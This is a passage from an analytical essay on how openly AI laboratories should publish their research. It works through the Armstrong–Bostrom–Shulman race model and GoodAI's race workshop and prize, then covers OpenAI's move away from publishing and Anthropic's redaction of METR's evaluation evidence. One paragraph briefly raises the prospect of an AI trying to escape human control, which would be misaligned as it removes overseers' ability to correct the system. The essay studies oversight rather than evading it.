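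In a note, Bostrom gives a simple model of how published ideas help small groups catch up. Suppose AGI requires three ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each of them in a given period. The lone researcher's chance of finding all three is one in a thousand. Ten researchers who work together have a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, so they are about 276 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

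There are several replies to this worry, some from Bostrom himself. Outsiders may help more with safety than with making AI powerful, because developers can easily fool themselves about safety. They find out quickly if their system can't play a game, but may not find out that it is dangerous until it is too late. Outside researchers may also care more about the public good than a company does. Bostrom adds that this argument fails for a laboratory that is unusually altruistic and careful, but warns that most laboratories will think they fit that description.

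If AGI is decades away, a laboratory gives up little by publishing an idea today, because the idea will have spread by then anyway. The laboratory could start open and close later, but then people can't take its early openness as assurance that it will share AGI once it has it. Providing that assurance was one of the main reasons for being open.

On this analysis, GoodAI risked little by publishing its roadmap and framework in 2016. The roadmap was mostly about goals, and the framework's ideas about method were too general to save a competitor much work. GoodAI did not put its plan for safety and society out for review, although Bostrom's argument gives the strongest reasons to publish that part.

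Consultation makes this choice harder, because reviewers need specific claims and some of those claims are useful to rivals. If GoodAI had found that its agents learned anomaly detection in half as many exercises after learning colours, publishing the result would have let critics test it but also let competitors copy it. A promise to stop training any agent that misbehaves when its rewards end is just as specific, but would hardly help anyone build a better agent. A laboratory can therefore state its safety commitments precisely even if it has to withhold details of its methods.

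### A model of the race

Bostrom's mixed verdict on revealing capabilities draws partly on a model he helped build. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

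Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions.

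Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would do better by changing its own choice alone. It depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same *s*. Cutting *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
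- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Weak teams take the most risk, because they can win only against teams that are weaker still.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team gets (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses. It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then its expected gain. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to choose *s* = *Δ*/*e*.

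If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses 1.

In a numerical example with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, Team A has a capability of 1.4 and Team B has 1.0. If neither team knows either capability, both choose *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Team A wins by 0.4 to 0, with no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, Team A chooses *s* = 0.7 and Team B chooses *s* = 0.5. Team A wins again, but with a 30% chance of disaster.

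If both teams know both capabilities, Team A sees that its lead is only 0.4 and cuts its safety to 0.4. Team B could then only draw level, even if it took no precautions. The chance of disaster is now 60%. Team A wins in all three cases, so the extra knowledge changes only the level of danger.

Knowing both teams' capabilities can also make the leader more cautious. If Team A has a capability of 1.8 and Team B has 0.2, Team A knows it is safe from being overtaken and takes every precaution. The last column of the table averages over all the capabilities the two teams might have.

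| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, 1.4 against 1.0 | Chance of disaster, 1.8 against 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 60% | 0% | 42% |

For two teams, when *µ* is at least 1 + *e*, the average is (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²) if each team knows only its own capability and *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²) if both teams know both capabilities. Public knowledge does worse on average here because the lead is less than 1 in three-quarters of races, and the leader then cuts its precautions.

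### What the result depends on

The safest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to this case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. A company that tests its models every week knows more than that, and keeping its results secret doesn't change what it knows. It can choose only between the lower two rows of the table, where the averages are 33% and 42%. Under other assumptions, the order of those two rows changes.

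| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, teams gain a lot by cutting corners but don't hate each other very much, and it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities. The last row is more worrying for a laboratory that wants to publish its methods. Going from two teams to five does far more harm than telling two teams about each other, and publishing methods is a good way to bring in more teams. (Extra teams can reduce the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak one.)

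The risk also depends on the enmity between teams, *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They note that secrecy can hinder trust. Suppose two teams with *µ* = 2 know only their own capabilities and face a 33% risk, as in the first row. If they tell each other everything and this lowers *e* from 1 to below about 0.76, the risk falls. Nobody has measured how much goodwill a published plan produces, so a laboratory can't use the model to decide whether to publish.

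The model also assumes that precautions only lower a team's chance of winning. In a LessWrong forum thread, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that developers may need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world. Suppose every team needs a safety level of at least 0.5 for its AI to work. Team B, with a capability of 1.0, can then score at most 0.5, so Team A can raise its safety almost to 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 10%. A regulator that enforced the same minimum would have the same effect, and the reader proposed adding one to the model.

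Later researchers stopped assuming that the race ends in a single move. In 2020, The Anh Han and three colleagues modelled a race with many rounds, in which a team that skips precautions moves faster but may suffer a setback or get caught. When the race was short, reckless teams tended to win. In some longer races, society did better if teams took more risks. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a setback ruins only the reckless team, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model ruins everyone.

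None of this describes a roadmap very closely. In the 2013 model, each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't learn anything useful from a rival's publications. Teams in the model can reveal only how capable they are, and GoodAI's 2016 drafts revealed little about GoodAI's capability.

### GoodAI's workshop and prize

GoodAI dealt with the worry by discussing the race publicly. Its AI Roadmap Institute held a workshop in Prague in May 2017, and *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) reported the results that November. The paper dates the workshop to 29 May, while GoodAI's list of events gives 28 May. The six participants were four people from GoodAI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Martin Holec, from a Czech university.

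The group wanted to know how to stop developers from neglecting safety in order to release a powerful AI sooner. It explored this question with roadmaps that were very different from GoodAI's list of skills. One shows the period before AGI as a series of situations, with the people, actions and risks that affect each. Another, which GoodAI had drawn before the meeting, starts when a company called C1 builds the first AGI. It branches with each decision that C1, a government or a criminal group might make, and colours the outcomes red, amber or green.

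Timing complicated the drawing of the maps, because a developer who expects AGI in five years will behave differently from one who expects it in fifty. Afanasjeva and colleagues therefore suggested planning with probabilities, such as a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years. They also worried that if developers keep announcing that AGI is near and it doesn't arrive, people may stop believing them and be unprepared when it does.

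Afanasjeva and colleagues called transparency essential to solving the problem. They wanted open safety research and suggested a kind of helpline where any developer could get safety advice without giving a name or describing the project. The idea was clever because it would let a company improve its precautions without revealing its capabilities, but it would be harder to give good advice to a caller who won't explain what the AI does. Citing the 2013 model, they also warned that some forms of cooperation might seem sensible but make AI less safe. They left identifying those forms to later work.

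The workshop helped to prepare the next round of GoodAI's General AI Challenge. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* reports that the round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and drew 194 registrations from 41 countries. Entrants sent in 59 submissions, about 30 for every 100 registrations, compared with fewer than three in the gradual-learning round. This time they could write a policy proposal, an analysis or a roadmap, with a summary of at most two pages, and didn't have to build anything.

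A panel scored the shortlisted entries with the authors' names removed, giving each entry up to three points each for impact, feasibility, acceptance by the people involved, ethics and novelty. Three winners received $3,000 each, and three runners-up received $2,000 each. One winner, Ehrik Aldana, wrote about how the perceived benefits and harms of AI affect international coordination. Among the runners-up, Gordon Worley proposed self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed an engineers' guild.

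The judges decided that no entry offered a complete and robust solution to the problems of a race. GoodAI responded that the next round would probably test solutions for robustness, which had not been one of the five criteria. It should have been, because an idea can be ethical, original and popular with developers but still fail if one of them breaks a voluntary agreement to take precautions. Each member of such an agreement has a reason to break it and get ahead.

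GoodAI said the round was meant to collect a wide range of ideas, and it did that well for $15,000. But neither the workshop nor the contest settled how much of its own research GoodAI should publish. An entrant could have answered that by marking which items in the 2016 roadmap would help a careless rival.

### OpenAI becomes less open

OpenAI also had to decide how much to reveal, with much more at stake. When it announced its founding in December 2015, it strongly encouraged its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk, one of the founders, explained that he thought the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have a monopoly.

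This addresses the danger of a monopoly but makes the race closer. Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code might build AIs with the same flaw, so the AIs meant to contain a dangerous one could fail in the same way.

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. OpenAI did not publish the exchange until 2024, during a dispute with Musk.

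In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. This is close to Bostrom's division, in which labs keep publishing safety work after they stop publishing their methods.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. In terms of the 2013 model, this was an attempt to lower *e*. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met the conditions, so the rival couldn't count on the promise.

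OpenAI's publications became less detailed. In February 2019, it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages that ended in November. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The sentence in OpenAI's Charter about publishing less had not mentioned competition.

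By October 2025, OpenAI was announcing goals and dates for automated research while keeping most of its methods secret. Bostrom's analysis would support much of that, but OpenAI may also just want to protect its trade secrets. Competitors can also infer from the dates how fast OpenAI expects to move, and Bostrom had mixed feelings about disclosing that kind of information.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

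The clearest recent case comes from the METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. On 5 November, METR published both a review of the company's risk report and a study of how much faster its research had become. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company had told them it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

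Readers did get METR's conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

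An outsider who sees only these numbers could reasonably believe that Anthropic had sped up a little or a lot. Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR did publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

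According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Anthropic would have good reason to withhold this, because a competitor that learns which expected obstacle turned out to be harmless can stop spending money on it. It is also what a government would most like to know, because it affects how soon AI might improve itself with little human help.

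The published conclusion also reveals information about capability. In the race model, a rival that learns the leader has doubled its speed might give up or, if it is close behind, drop its precautions to keep up. Anthropic let METR reveal the conclusion but withheld details that could help a competitor catch up. That is a defensible compromise between public warning and secrecy, though the public has to trust METR's judgement.

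In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had explained in September why that trust is a problem. She works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Financial auditors can keep a company's books private because their profession has settled rules for reading them. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims an evaluator could simply check. If evaluators keep their evidence secret, other scientists can't help develop such rules.

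Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for METR's full report. Pip White (2026) refused in her reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

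Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that Anthropic could keep the material from the public, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also argued that the company's reasoning added to fears that AI developers put competition before public safety.

That accusation isn't quite fair, because keeping information from careless competitors could be good for safety. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. Byrne's request separates the safety reason from the commercial one better than his criticism does, because a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI. Anthropic would lose little by showing the committee the evidence, apart from the risk of a leak. If the company refuses again, it will need a better reason than the one it gave on 4 December.

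Anthropic could also promise to publish the redacted material after a fixed time. Details of how it trained its models in mid-2026 will be worth less to competitors in 2028, when other laboratories have found their own solutions, but researchers could still use them to check whether METR had judged the evidence well.

### What the law requires

Current law requires developers to publish some information about safety and training data, but not their research plans. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring plans. Under the act, the largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new advanced model.

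If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is more than GoodAI or LeCun promised their readers, although the developer doesn't have to ask for comments or explain what it did with them. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

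The developer also has to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using its most advanced models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, so the state already uses the kind of confidential disclosure that Byrne asked for. However, a summary contains much less than METR saw.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also prepare technical documentation, which they have to give to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about important risks in filings. Anthropic stated in one such filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

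Anthropic and other companies promised more than the law requires when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A laboratory that wants criticism of its roadmap, as GoodAI did in 2016, must still decide for itself what to show and to whom.
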